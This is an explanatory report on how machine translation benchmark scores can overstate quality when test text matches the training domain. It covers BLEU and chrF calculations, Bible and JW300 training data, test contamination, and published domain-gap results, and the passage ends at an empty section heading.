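# Why machine translation benchmark scores can overstate quality on other kinds of text

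## What a translation score measures and what a domain is

Developers usually judge a machine translation system on a benchmark, a fixed set of sentences that humans have already translated. Software scores the system's output by comparing it with the human translations. The score measures quality on the kind of text in the benchmark, and the same system can do much worse on other kinds. The problem is worst for languages whose only large body of translated text is the Bible or other religious writing.

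Adelani, Alabi and colleagues (2022), in *A Few Thousand Translations Go A Long Way!*, studied this situation in 16 African languages. They further trained M2M-100, a translation model that covers 100 languages, on religious text alone, then tested it on both religious text and news. It did much worse on the news in every language, losing about 95 percent of its score in the worst case. An evaluator who had only the religious test would have had little warning of this. One Luganda sentence in the study was about Murasaki Shikibu, who wrote the world's first full novel. In the model's English version, her name became "Murshach Shikib" and the novel became "a full scroll of the first in all the earth".

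Models have changed a good deal since 2022, but the text they are trained on has changed less. *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul--English* (2026) describes a system for a language of northeast India that is still trained mostly on sentences from a Bible translation. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system covering more than 1,600 languages, reports that the large multilingual collections still lean towards religious and formal text.

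### Building and testing a system

Machine translation uses parallel text, meaning sentences paired with their translations. Pairing Bible translations takes little work because chapter and verse numbers match across languages. Adelani and colleagues got about 31,000 pairs from a complete Bible this way.

Developers divide the pairs into a training set, which is the largest, a small validation set that helps them decide when to stop training, and a test set that they hold back until the end. Rowe, Gow-Smith and Hepple (2025), in *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain*, had 38,578 sentences in Guinea-Bissau Creole with translations. They put 1,000 everyday sentences from a dictionary into the test set and 1,000 sentences from the Bible and a Jehovah's Witnesses magazine into the validation set, which left 36,578 for training. Earlier projects with Bible data,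 one of them covering more than 1,000 languages, had tested on held-out Bible verses, which were new to the model but were the same kind of text it had trained on. In both designs, the evaluator compares the model's output with a human translation of each test sentence, called the reference translation.

Two kinds of model are used for machine translation. An encoder-decoder model has one part that turns the source sentence into a set of numerical vectors and another that generates the translation from them, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (Saunders, 2021) explains that each training example is a source sentence paired with its translation. A large language model usually has no separate encoder. Its developers train it to predict the next token in a huge quantity of text, most of it without translations.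 The user types an instruction and a source sentence, perhaps with a few sample translations, and takes the model's continuation as the translation. The distinction between the two kinds is not sharp, and Alastruey and colleagues built one system of each kind on the same base model, LLaMA 3. For an evaluator, the practical difference is in the training data. Anyone who has the sentence pairs used to train an encoder-decoder model from scratch can list the kinds of text in them, but the contents of a large language model's training data are much harder to establish.

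Many developers start from an existing model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Adelani and colleagues had only 2,000 to 7,000 news sentences for this in most of their languages, and they made three passes over the data at each stage. A fine-tuned model can fit the new data too closely and lose abilities it had before, a problem Saunders discusses at length.

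A low-resource language is one with little parallel text available for training. The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much there is. Nigerian Pidgin has about 75 million speakers, and Adelani and colleagues found 23,000 sentence pairs of religious text for it. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) had 13.9 million German-English sentence pairs from film and television subtitles alone.

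### What counts as a domain

Researchers disagree about what a domain is. Koehn and Knowles give the customary definition, "a corpus from a specific source", which may differ from other domains in topic, genre, style or level of formality. The source sets the boundary, and the other properties come with it because they occur together in real collections. *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul--English* lists what came with the Bible in its training data: religious and archaic vocabulary, a rigid and formal sentence structure, and a disproportionate number of proper names. A newspaper may differ on every one of these. If a system scores lower on the newspaper than on the Bible, an evaluator cannot tell from the score which difference caused the drop.

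Saunders, following earlier work, divides a domain into provenance (where the text comes from), topic (its subject, visible mostly in the vocabulary) and genre (its function, register, syntax and style). A company's job advertisement and its product specification may share a topic and many words but belong to different genres. *Defining Boundaries* (2024) cites an argument that sentence type matters too. Saunders also objects to using provenance as the only marker of a domain, because the source of a new sentence may be unknown, and because topics and genres overlap while source labels do not. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) points out that many single sentences are neutral and could come from anywhere.

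These objections matter most to someone building a system that must guess the domain of each incoming sentence. For measurement, the source-based definition works better. As Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami (2026) explains in *Toward Domain-Specific Machine Translation and Quality Estimation Systems*, other researchers can check where a dataset came from, while a label such as "medical" covers everything from clinical reports to public health texts. But the source-based definition is coarse. The Bible usually counts as one domain, although, as Rowe and colleagues note, the Old Testament has poetry, genealogies and legal language and the New Testament has parables and letters.

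Test text is in-domain if it is the same kind of text as the training text, and out-of-domain if it is not. Domain mismatch occurs when a system must translate text from a different domain than the text it trained on. A domain gap is the difference between a system's scores on two domains, whatever the cause. Either can occur without the other. Koehn and Knowles trained one neural system on legal, medical, software, Koran and subtitle text combined. It scored 45.1 on medical text and 17.9 on the Koran, although its training data included both.

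### Scoring a sentence by hand

Those two figures are BLEU scores, which stand in for human judgement. People who rate translations often give separate marks for adequacy (how much of the source meaning the output keeps) and fluency (how naturally the output reads by itself). A translation can do well on one and badly on the other. The religious-only model of Adelani and colleagues turned a Bambara sentence about a transition resting on three pillars into passable French about "trois sauterelles" (three grasshoppers).

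Human rating is slow and expensive. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, therefore proposed a score that a computer can calculate from the output and the reference alone. It runs from 0 to 100 and depends on how many short word sequences the two texts share. A sequence of n consecutive words is an n-gram, and BLEU normally uses lengths one to four. For each length n the precision is

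pₙ = (n-grams in the output that match the reference) ÷ (all n-grams in the output)

The matches are "clipped": a word that occurs twice in the reference can match at most twice, so an output cannot gain by repeating "the". Precision alone would favour very short outputs, which is why the formula includes a brevity penalty. With c for the length of the output and r for the length of the reference,

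BP = 1 if c > r, otherwise exp(1 − r/c)

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

*Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, a companion paper by Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), reports that single-word matches correlated best with human ratings of adequacy, and that longer matches correlated with ratings of fluency.

The other common score, chrF, works with sequences of one to six characters, so a word with the wrong ending still earns partial credit. P is the share of the output's character sequences that occur in the reference, averaged over the six lengths. R is the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output, averaged the same way. Then

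chrF = 100 × (1 + β²) × P × R ÷ (β² × P + R)

The usual setting is β = 2, which gives R more weight than P. A variant, chrF++, adds sequences of one and two words to the average. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) describes the standard implementation, which removes spaces before counting characters.

In an invented example from a health leaflet, the reference is "Wash your hands with clean water." and the system's output is "Wash your hands with holy water." Each sentence has seven words, counting the full stop as a word.

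| Length n | Words: matched / in output | Characters: matched / in output | Characters: matched / in reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6/7 | 24/27 | 24/28 |
| 2 | 4/6 | 21/26 | 21/27 |
| 3 | 2/5 | 19/25 | 19/26 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 17/24 | 17/25 |
| 5 | not used | 15/23 | 15/24 |
| 6 | not used | 13/22 | 13/23 |

The lengths are equal, so the brevity penalty is 1, and BLEU is 100 × (6/7 × 4/6 × 2/5 × 1/4)^(1/4) = 48.9. For chrF, P is 0.735 and R is 0.706, which gives a score of 71.2. The chrF++ score is 72.4.

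One wrong word out of six has cut the BLEU score by about half, because it breaks every longer sequence that contains it. "Pure water", a fair translation, would also have scored 48.9. Omitting the adjective would have given a brevity penalty of 0.85 and a score of 51.2. Many such accidents even out over a whole test set, so people use these scores to evaluate systems and seldom to evaluate single sentences. Neither formula uses the source sentence.

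### From a test score to quality in use

Suppose that every translation has a quality Q, for instance a human adequacy rating out of 100. The average rating on a test set is an estimate of the average quality over the distribution from which someone drew the test sentences. It is an estimate for that distribution and no other. People who use the system draw their sentences from a different one, a mixture of domains. If w is a domain's share of use and Q the average quality in that domain, then

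expected quality in use = sum over all domains of (w × Q)

The following figures are invented. A system gets an average adequacy rating of 80 on religious text, 25 on news and 20 on educational text. Its developers tested it on religious text and published the 80. Its users have other needs:

| Domain | Share of use | Adequacy rating | Share × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious text | 10% | 80 | 8.0 |
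| News | 50% | 25 | 12.5 |
| Education | 40% | 20 | 8.0 |
| All use | 100% | | 28.5 |

The expected quality is 28.5, even though the benchmark figure of 80 is correct. For a Bible society whose use was 90 percent religious text, with the rest split evenly between the other two domains, the same ratings would give 74.25, and the benchmark would be a reasonable guide.

A bigger test of the same kind would not help either. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, 1,000 test sentences already estimate the religious average to within about 1.2 points. Ten thousand would narrow that margin, but the estimate would still be around 80. The formula also shows where improvement would help most. Perfect translation of religious text, a rating of 100, would raise the expected quality only from 28.5 to 30.5, while raising the news rating by the same 20 points would bring it to 38.5.

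The sum is valid only if a rating means the same thing in every domain. This is hard to ensure even with human raters. Papineni and colleagues complained that rating committees and criteria changed from one evaluation to the next, so comparing the results was often futile. Using BLEU scores in the formula raises two further difficulties.

BLEU adds up the matches and the n-grams over the whole test set before multiplying the precisions and taking the root, so it is not an average of sentence scores. Suppose the "holy water" sentence shares a test set with a 21-word sentence, as long as its reference, in which three single words match but no sequence of two or more words does. Scored separately and without smoothing (a small correction for zero counts), the sentences get 48.9 and 0, an average of 24.4. Scored together, they have precisions of 9/28, 4/26, 2/24 and 1/22, and a BLEU score of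 11.7. Long sentences carry more weight, and a domain with hardly any four-word matches can lower the joint score out of proportion to its share of the test set. The same caution applies to chrF, which also pools its counts before combining them.

Second, a BLEU score depends on much besides quality. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored a single English-Finnish system at 22.04 with one reference translation per sentence and at 25.25 with two. Different ways of splitting the text into words moved some scores by as much as 1.8 points. Scores also vary with the language. *Machine Translation between English and Syriac* (2026) compares older, statistical systems trained on similar amounts of text, and finds 44.30 for Aramaic into Hebrew and 0.18 for English into Nyishi. Domains can differ in the same way, since a collection full of stock phrases offers more long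 matches than one with free wording. Some of the difference between 45.1 on medical text and 17.9 on the Koran may therefore come from the texts themselves, but we can't tell how much from the two scores alone. Anyone who wants a single figure for expected use does better to weight adequacy ratings made by the same people on the same scale, and to report BLEU scores for different domains separately.

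## How testing on the training domain raises the score

Developers who test a system on the same kind of text it was trained on usually do so because they have little else to use. In many languages, the translated text available for training and testing comes from the same few publishers, and most of it is religious.

### Where the parallel text comes from

The Bible covers the most languages. Liu, Ryan and Hulden (2021), in *The Usefulness of Bibles in Low-Resource Machine Translation*, counted 2,172 versions in 1,482 languages on the website Bible.com. Åkerman, Baines and colleagues (2023), in *The eBible Corpus*, collected only translations whose licences allow reuse, 1,009 of them in 833 languages, and put one verse on each line so that developers can pair any two translations. Roughly a quarter of the translations are in languages of Papua New Guinea. Many include only the New Testament,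 which has 7,957 verses, compared with about 31,000 in a full Bible.

The other large source is the Jehovah's Witnesses, who publish magazines and web articles in hundreds of languages. JW300, collected from their website, has about 109 million sentences in 343 languages, according to *Contextual Text Embeddings for Twi* (2021). Small languages typically have 50,000 to 100,000 sentences in it. The style is more modern than the Bible's, but *Neural machine translation for low-resource languages* (2017) calls the two kinds of text "quite similar" and therefore adds a news test.

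Counts for three languages show how little text there may be outside the training domain. The Yorùbá counts come from *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025), those for Guinea-Bissau Creole from Rowe and colleagues, and those for Cherokee from *ChrEn* (Zhang, Frey and Bansal, 2020).

| Language | Religious sentence pairs | Other or mixed | Religious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yorùbá | 490,631 | 20,100 | 96% |
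| Guinea-Bissau Creole | 36,975 | 1,603 | 96% |
| Cherokee | 7,957 | 6,194 | 56% |

Every non-religious sentence used for testing is one fewer for training. Rowe and colleagues set aside 1,000 of their 1,603 dictionary sentences to test everyday language. A project that has only a Bible has no such sentences to set aside.

### Shared words, names and formulas

The simplest reason a matched test raises the score is that most of its words appear in the training data. Zhang and colleagues kept their 512 newspaper sentence pairs apart and split the rest, mostly the New Testament and novels, at random. In the random development set, which they used for tuning, 13 percent of the distinct English words were missing from the training data, compared with 42 percent in the news development set. For Cherokee, which builds long words out of many parts, the figures were 38 and 68 percent. A system has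 to guess at words it hasn't seen in training, and as the "holy water" example showed, one wrong word also keeps the longer sequences that include it from matching.

In Cherokee-to-English translation, a neural system had the best score on the matched test, 15.8 BLEU, but scored only 1.5 on news. The best news score, 6.5, came from an older statistical system that scored 14.5 on the matched test. A developer who chose by the matched score would have picked the system that was much worse on news. A co-author of the study who speaks Cherokee compared neural and statistical output without knowing which was which, and preferred the neural output for 43 of 50 matched sentences but only 16 of 50 news sentences.

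Religious text is also repetitive. The Gospel of Matthew opens with a genealogy that repeats the pattern "Abraham became the father of Isaac" for more than a dozen verses. A system trained on most of these verses only needs to insert the right names to translate the rest. Åkerman and colleagues note that accuracy can be higher on verses with a repeating pattern, and on passages such as parables that occur in more than one Gospel.

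A Cherokee example shows how much a repeated phrase can raise a score. The reference is "They are not of the world, even as I am not of the world." The neural system's output was "I am not the world, even as I am not of the world." The first half has the wrong subject, so the statement about "them" is lost. Scored alone, the output still gets a BLEU score of 74.1, because 13 of its 15 words (counting punctuation) and 9 of its 12 four-word sequences match the reference. The same wording occurs two verses earlier in the Gospel of John. Since 85 percent of the non-news pairs were in the training set, the system had probably trained on the earlier verse.

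Removing exact copies from the training data solves only part of this problem. *The Low-Resource Double Bind* (2021) describes a shared group of test sets for African languages that consist of the most frequent sentences in JW300. Their creators removed those sentences from the training data. But frequent sentences are often stock phrases, and a filter for exact copies misses slightly different versions.

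*Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020) reports scores for several African languages on JW300 and on other text. A system for Dendi, a West African language, had only 6,937 training pairs but scored 22.30 on JW300. When people corrected its translations of COVID-19 material, the original output scored 0.27 against the corrected versions. Such comparisons usually favour the system because the corrector starts from its output. The scores also depend on how much each corrector decides to change, which may be why Yorùbá scored higher on the COVID-19 text (85.92) than on JW300 (38.62).

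### Neighbouring sentences and the same translator

A random split of a continuous text puts one verse in the test set and leaves the verses before and after it in the training set. Neighbouring verses share people, places, topic and often wording. Åkerman and colleagues set aside 250 random verses for testing and 250 for validation, then fine-tuned a small version of NLLB, Meta's translation model for about 200 languages, on the rest. They repeated this five times. Across eight language pairs, median scores ranged from 21.7 to 35.1 BLEU. They describe the random test as an upper bound and expected more realistic tests to give lower scores.

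One of those tests follows the order in which Bible translators often work. The model trains on the New Testament without Romans and Revelation, then translates those two books. Language pairs that have only a New Testament give the fairest comparison of the two designs, because the model trains on a similar amount of text in both, roughly 7,500 and 7,100 verses.

| Translation pair | Random verses | Romans | Revelation |
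|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa to Dangaléat | 29.9 | 18.9 | 16.0 |
| Kuanua to Kandas | 35.1 | 23.2 | 28.6 |
| Nepali to Eastern Tamang | 31.5 | 23.3 | 23.3 |

The scores are 6.5 to 13.9 points lower on the held-out books, even though all of the text is from the Bible. Not all of the difference comes from the split. Translators leave Romans and Revelation until late because these books are hard to translate, and they may be hard for a machine too. From Hindi into Eastern Panjabi, however, the score hardly changed, with 30.5 on random verses, 30.0 on Romans and 29.2 on Revelation.

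Another of their tests points to the effect of retold passages. The model trained on Mark alone and translated Matthew, which contains some of the same passages. In six of the eight language pairs it scored lower than under the random split, as expected after training on a single short book, but in the other two it scored at least as high. The same models did much worse on five of the New Testament letters, so holding out a whole Gospel still leaves much overlap with the other Gospels.

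Sliwa and Hassani (2026), in *Machine Translation between English and Syriac (East Syriac Dialect)*, also used random splits of 38,847 sentence pairs from the Bible. Their best system scored 23.54 BLEU. When they cut the training share from 95 to 70 percent, their basic system's score fell from 22.54 to 17.81. They attributed the drop to having less training data, but a smaller training set also contains fewer neighbouring verses and near copies of each test verse, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

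A system can also score higher when the same person translated the training text and the test references, because it has learned that person's choices. Most sentences have several good translations, and BLEU measures overlap with the one in the reference. In the Cherokee data, 96 percent of the sentences outside the news come either from the 1860 New Testament or from books that Myrtle Driver Johnson translated alone or with a colleague. Three other people translated the newspaper articles, and only one of them translated anything else in the data, a 56-sentence children's text. The news test therefore changed both the subject and the translators, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much of the drop in score came from the change of translators.

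*Neural Machine Translation for South Africa's Official Languages* (2020) reports that most of its systems scored above 40 BLEU on held-out JW300 text and did worse on a government test set. It gives two possible explanations. The domain was different, and the government set had four professional translations of each sentence, so a good output might match none of them. The second explanation is weak if the software compared each output with all four at once, because extra references normally raise a BLEU score.

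### Test sentences in the training data

Contamination means that test sentences, or near copies of them, appear in the training data. *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (Toutou, Harb and Basta, 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce a 2024 result of 61.5 BLEU for translating Egyptian hieroglyphs into German. The released model scored only 37.0. The researchers then searched the training data for the 50 German test references. They found 15 word for word and another that differed only in its brackets.

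They scored five models separately on the 16 contaminated sentences and the 34 clean ones. These were the released model, a model made by rerunning its training script, and three models they trained with a newer recipe. The table gives BLEU scores, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | All 50 | 16 contaminated | 34 clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 37.0 | 60.3 (37.9–88.0) | 30.9 (16.2–43.6) |
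| Rerun of the script | 42.2 | 77.5 (51.5–93.4) | 33.8 (20.1–48.2) |
| M2M-100 Hybrid | 46.8 | 83.8 (62.5–100.0) | 37.3 (23.6–49.8) |
| M2M-100 Conservative | 47.3 | 77.9 (59.2–92.8) | 39.2 (25.0–50.9) |
| mBART-50 | 41.9 | 72.8 (55.7–92.4) | 33.7 (18.3–47.1) |

Contaminated sentences score 29 to 47 points higher than clean ones, but the size of the gap is uncertain because there are so few sentences. The two intervals are separate for four of the five models but overlap for the released model, although the paper's text states that they do not overlap for any. COMET-22, a neural model trained on human ratings of translations, also gave the contaminated sentences higher scores for all five.

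The effect is smaller over the whole test set: each model scores 6 to 10 points higher on the full set of 50 sentences than on the clean ones alone. Contamination at that rate would not explain the original 61.5, and Toutou and colleagues could not determine the source of that figure without the original outputs.

The duplicates arise because the texts repeat short phrases. Thirteen of the 16 sentences are short medical instructions such as "Werde getrunken" (be drunk), and the German for "be cooked" occurs 87 times in the training data. The original project had split its data by sentence, so all 33 documents in the test set had also supplied training sentences. Toutou and colleagues removed those documents and trained one model further on the remaining data. Its score on the 16 sentences fell only from 77.9 to 73.3, because eight of them also occurred in other documents. Searching for duplicate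 hieroglyphs would not have removed all the overlap either, because for 10 of the 16, at least one training sentence had the same German translation but almost completely different hieroglyphs.

Memory probably does not explain the whole gap. A two-word instruction is easier to translate than a religious text, whether or not it is in the training data, and the study did not compare the contaminated sentences with clean ones of equal length. Toutou and colleagues also tried a simple lookup, which found the training sentence with the most similar hieroglyphs and copied its German translation. It scored 22.0 on the 16 sentences, far below any of the models, so the models were doing more than copying the closest match.

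Multilingual Bible data makes memorising easier because each verse appears in many source languages with the same target-language translation. *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* (2024) reports that multilingual systems got high scores by retrieving sentences from the training set instead of translating. The researchers noticed this because the scores varied unusually widely. Many outputs for samples from the training set had perfect scores. Rephrasing the repeated target sentences reduced the problem.

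### Children's stories

Children's stories have short sentences and a small vocabulary, so a system trained on them should meet few unknown words and need little reordering when tested on similar stories. Its scores should therefore be high, but there is little evidence to confirm this. The closest is the Cherokee data, which includes 3,029 sentence pairs from *Charlotte's Web* and 445 from seven shorter children's books, together about a quarter of the non-news data. However, Zhang and colleagues mixed these sentences with the New Testament and an adult novel, and gave one score for the mixture. A clean comparison would need a system trained on stories and scored separately on stories and other text, and no published study seems to have done this.

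The evidence about sentence length is better. Rowe and colleagues trained some models on the shorter half of their religious sentences and others on the longer half. The models trained on short sentences did better on the dictionary test, where most sentences are short, and those trained on long sentences did better on the religious validation set. How well a test matches the training data therefore depends partly on sentence length.

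Short, simple sentences can still score low. The dictionary sentences are for language learners, and a typical one is "My grandfather suffered a heart attack." Training on the best mix of Bible and Jehovah's Witnesses text gave an average of only 4.23 BLEU on them.

### Human ratings can share the problem

Human ratings can also overstate quality on other kinds of text if the rated sentences come from the training domain. Sliwa and Hassani planned to use web articles that the system had not trained on, but the 20 English sentences they chose were all on biblical topics. Eleven native speakers rated the Syriac translations from 1 to 5, and the averages were 3.42 for adequacy and 3.34 for fluency.

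Three sentences averaged above 4 for adequacy and fluency together. "Moses was born in Egypt" scored highest, at 4.27, followed by one about the resurrection of Jesus (4.09) and one about peace in a valley (4.05). All are short and use words that are common in the Bible. But the worst-rated sentence, about God's promise to Abraham of descendants as numerous as the stars, was also biblical and averaged 2.68. Within this set, length and sentence structure probably made more difference than vocabulary. The ratings don't show how well the system would translate a school notice or a clinic form. Sliwa and Hassani warn that their scores apply only to a narrow domain. They also obtained non-religious text from the Kurdistan Region's education ministry, but too late to use it.

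### The match matters more than the subject

Training and testing on government text can raise scores, as it can with scripture. *Leveraging the Cross-Domain & Cross-Linguistic Corpus for Low Resource NMT* (2025) describes models for Bhili, a language of India. When translating from Bhili into Hindi, a model fine-tuned on government text scored 60.09 chrF++ on government text and 33.40 on schoolbook text. Models did better when the training and test text had more similar word distributions.

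A matched test can also exaggerate an improvement. When Rowe and colleagues added 300 to 600 dictionary sentences to their religious training data, in some runs repeating them several times, the score on the dictionary test rose by 4.0 to 6.7 BLEU. But a native speaker who rated output from models trained with and without 600 of these sentences found hardly any difference. Rowe and colleagues suspect that both sets of translations were too poor for an improvement to show. Or the models may have mainly learned the dictionary's short format and usual wording, which would raise BLEU on the dictionary test.

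Training and testing on the same domain does not guarantee a high score. Liu and colleagues trained and tested on randomly split Bible verses and got at most 11.36 BLEU from Basque into English and 10.99 from Navajo into English. Both languages have complicated word forms, and about 22,000 training verses were not enough for a model trained from scratch. Adding nearly 15,000 dictionary examples lowered the Basque score to 9.56. Rowe and colleagues point out that the test contained only Bible verses, so it could not show whether the dictionary had helped with other kinds of text.

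The clearest counterexample to the idea that religious text is simply easy is Kokborok, a language of northeast India with about 1.5 million speakers. Nyalang and Debbarma (2026), in *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok*, fine-tuned NLLB on three kinds of text:

- 9,284 professionally translated sentence pairs on subjects such as health, education and technology
- 1,769 pairs from the Bible
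- 24,999 everyday English sentences that Google's Gemini had translated into Kokborok

From Kokborok into English, the system scored 38.56 BLEU on general text and 28.03 on the Bible. Nyalang and Debbarma attribute the difference to the general text's closer match with the professionally translated training data. Their test design supports this, because they drew the 500 general test sentences at random from the same documents as much of that data. They checked that no English test sentence was also in the training set, but because of the shared documents, 38.56 may still be too high an estimate for general text from elsewhere.

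In the other direction, from English into Kokborok, the order reverses, with 15.25 on general text and 17.30 on the Bible. By chrF the two are almost level, at 47.67 and 47.11. Similarity to the training data is not the only influence on these scores, and the amount of data also matters. The best system in a 2025 competition had trained only on Bible text, yet it scored only 2.99 BLEU into English on a Bible test.

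## How far scores fall on a different kind of text

To measure a domain gap, a researcher needs one system's scores on at least two kinds of text. To find how much of the gap comes from a mismatch between training and test text, the researcher also needs a second system, trained on the kind of text that the first translated badly. Few studies have both. The two clearest experiments are from 2017 and 2019, and their figures describe the systems of that time. Later studies of low-resource languages mostly used less data and simpler designs.

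### Five systems and five kinds of text

Koehn and Knowles collected German-English text from five sources: European Union law, medical documents, software, translations of the Koran, and subtitles. They trained a separate neural system on each source and a sixth on all five together, then tested every system on text from each source. The table gives BLEU scores, with a row for each system and a column for each test set.

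| Training text | Sentence pairs | Law | Medical | Software | Koran | Subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 715,372 | 31.1 | 12.1 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Medical | 1,104,752 | 3.9 | 39.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Software | 337,817 | 1.9 | 6.5 | 42.1 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| Koran | 480,421 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Subtitles | 13,873,398 | 7.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 9.0 | 25.9 |
| All five | 16,511,760 | 30.5 | 45.1 | 35.3 | 17.9 | 26.4 |

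The single-domain systems average 30.9 across the five in-domain scores and 3.9 across the twenty out-of-domain scores. The Koran system is the extreme case, scoring 15.9 on the Koran, 0.4 on law and 0.0 on medical text. A developer who tested it only on the Koran would have known that it was weak, but not that it was useless for everything else.

Scores within a column are all on the same test sentences, so the differences between them must come from the training. Across a row, the test sentences change along with how closely they match the training text, which mixes the two effects. On the law test, the law system scored 31.1 and the best of the other single-domain systems scored 7.0. All the scores in the Koran column are low, even for the system trained on the Koran. One likely reason is that the Koran has only about 6,200 verses, so the 480,421 sentence pairs must include each verse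 in many different translations. An output that follows one translator's wording will score poorly against another translator's reference.

The amount of training text made some difference. The subtitle system had by far the most, and it did best outside its own domain. But the medical system had three times as many sentence pairs as the software system and did worse on average outside its domain (2.0 against 3.5). The software system had about one fortieth as much data as the subtitle system but scored 42.1 on the software test, where the subtitle system scored 9.2.

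Training one system on all five domains nearly removed the problem. The combined system scored within a point of the law specialist on legal text and beat the specialists for medical text, the Koran and subtitles in their own domains. It was clearly worse only on software. A system can therefore cover several very different domains if its training data includes them.

Koehn and Knowles also trained older, statistical systems on the same data. These averaged 31.7 in-domain, about the same as the neural systems. Out-of-domain, they averaged 6.8 and outscored the neural systems in 17 of the 20 tests. Some of the loss was therefore specific to the neural systems of 2017. The five domains are unusually different from each other, much more so than, say, news commentary and parliamentary debates, so drops this large are near the upper end of what an evaluator should expect.

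### How much of the drop comes from mismatch

Two years later, *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller, Rios and Sennrich, 2019) tested the Transformer, the neural network design that most translation models still use, on text from the same five sources. The researchers trained a system on 1.1 million medical sentence pairs and tested it on 2,000 pairs from each domain. It scored 61.5 on medical text and averaged 11.7 on the other four domains. A statistical system trained on the same data scored 58.4 and 11.8, so the neural system's three-point lead on medical text disappeared on the other domains.

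A gap of 50 points might mean that the system had the wrong training data, or that medical text is simply easier to score well on. To find out, Müller and colleagues trained another system on all five domains. Three quantities can then be calculated for each of the other domains:

raw gap = 61.5 − score of the medical system

recovered = score of the all-domain system − score of the medical system

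remaining = raw gap − recovered

| Test text | Medical system | All-domain system | Raw gap | Recovered | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 25.3 | 62.3 | 36.2 | 37.0 | −0.8 |
| Software | 17.1 | 44.7 | 44.4 | 27.6 | 16.8 |
| Subtitles | 3.4 | 18.5 | 58.1 | 15.1 | 43.0 |
| Koran | 1.1 | 15.9 | 60.4 | 14.8 | 45.6 |

For law, mismatch explains the whole gap, because the system scored slightly higher on law than on medical text once its training data included law. For the Koran, matching training data recovered only about a quarter of the gap, so the remaining 45.6 points must have other causes, such as translators' freedom in wording a verse. Müller and colleagues concluded that the four other domains were not inherently harder to translate. Their figures support this for law, but the system still scored below 19 on subtitles and the Koran when its training data included them.

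Mismatch still matters for the Koran. The all-domain system's score of 15.9 roughly indicates what a system of this kind could achieve on that test, and the medical system scored 93 percent lower. On law, the medical system scored 59 percent lower than the all-domain system. The subtraction shows how much of the difference between two scores would go away with better training data. The percentage is more useful to someone who needs to translate a particular kind of text, because it shows how much of the attainable score is lost to the mismatch.

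The calculation has several weaknesses. The most serious is that BLEU points are not equivalent across test sets, so subtracting a Koran score from a medical score has no exact meaning. The "recovered" column avoids this problem because it compares scores on the same sentences. However, the all-domain system trained on about 3.7 million pairs instead of 1.1 million, so some of the recovery may come from having more text of any kind. Its medical score stayed almost the same (61.4), which suggests that extra text from other domains did little by itself, though that score may have had little room to rise. Müller and colleagues also cut the subtitles from 22.5 million pairs to 1 million so that they would not dominate the training data. With all of them, the system might have recovered more of the subtitle gap.

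Unknown words account for part of the mismatch. The medical training data lacked 2.4 percent of the words in the medical test, 9.4 percent of those in the law test, and 18 to 20 percent of those in the other three domains. But software text had the most unknown words and scored 17.1, far above the Koran and subtitles. Human raters confirmed that the low-scoring translations were bad. On average, 35 percent of the neural system's out-of-domain outputs were at least partly fluent but inadequate, compared with 2 percent in-domain.

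Müller and colleagues ran a smaller test on Romansh, a Swiss language with about 40,000 native speakers. A system trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, mostly law and government press releases, scored 52.5 on similar text and 18.9 on blog posts, a fall of 64 percent. They did not train a system on blog posts, so it is unknown how much of the fall came from the mismatch between training and test text.

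### From religious text to news in African languages

The work of Adelani and colleagues on African languages is closer to the situation of a developer who has little but scripture. For M2M-100 fine-tuned on religious text, they reported the loss of BLEU on news as a relative drop:

relative drop = 1 − (news score ÷ religious score)

The table gives the seven languages for which they stated a figure, with details of the religious training text.

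| Language | Sentence pairs | Source | Already covered by M2M-100 | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghomálá' | 8,000 | New Testament | No | 95.5% |
| Bambara | 28,000 | Bible | No | 93.5% |
| Luo | 31,000 | Bible | No | 93.5% |
| Setswana | 870,000 | JW300 | Yes | 71% |
| Swahili | 872,000 | JW300 | Yes | 69.3% |
| Zulu | 667,000 | JW300 | Yes | 67% |
| Naija (Nigerian Pidgin) | 23,000 | JW300 | No | 59.3% |

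Adelani and colleagues link larger drops to smaller amounts of religious text, from which they say the model did not learn enough of the language to translate news. The table is also consistent with two other explanations. The three languages with the largest drops had only Bible text, while the rest had JW300, which includes lifestyle and opinion columns. M2M-100 had also never been trained on those three languages, whereas it already covered Setswana, Swahili and Zulu. Seven languages are too few to separate these causes. Naija had the smallest drop despite its small corpus, and Adelani and colleagues suggest this is because it is so similar to English, the other language in the pair.

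A relative drop also does not show the starting score. A 95.5 percent drop takes a score of 20 down to 0.9 and a score of 4 down to 0.2, and neither result is usable. For Zulu, a system that scored 30 on religious text would still score about 10 on news.

These comparisons have no control like the all-domain system, so news could in principle just be harder than religious text, but another experiment in the study makes that unlikely to be the main cause of the drop. Adelani and colleagues fine-tuned M2M-100 on news and tested it on Wikipedia and religious text in eight languages, using a variant of BLEU that splits words into smaller pieces. Religious text scored lower in every language and in both translation directions. From English into Igbo, the model scored 19.9 on Wikipedia and 10.3 on religious text. It had also scored lower on religious text before fine-tuning. Religious text evidently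 has no general advantage, and scores high when the system has trained on it.

### How much text from the new domain is needed

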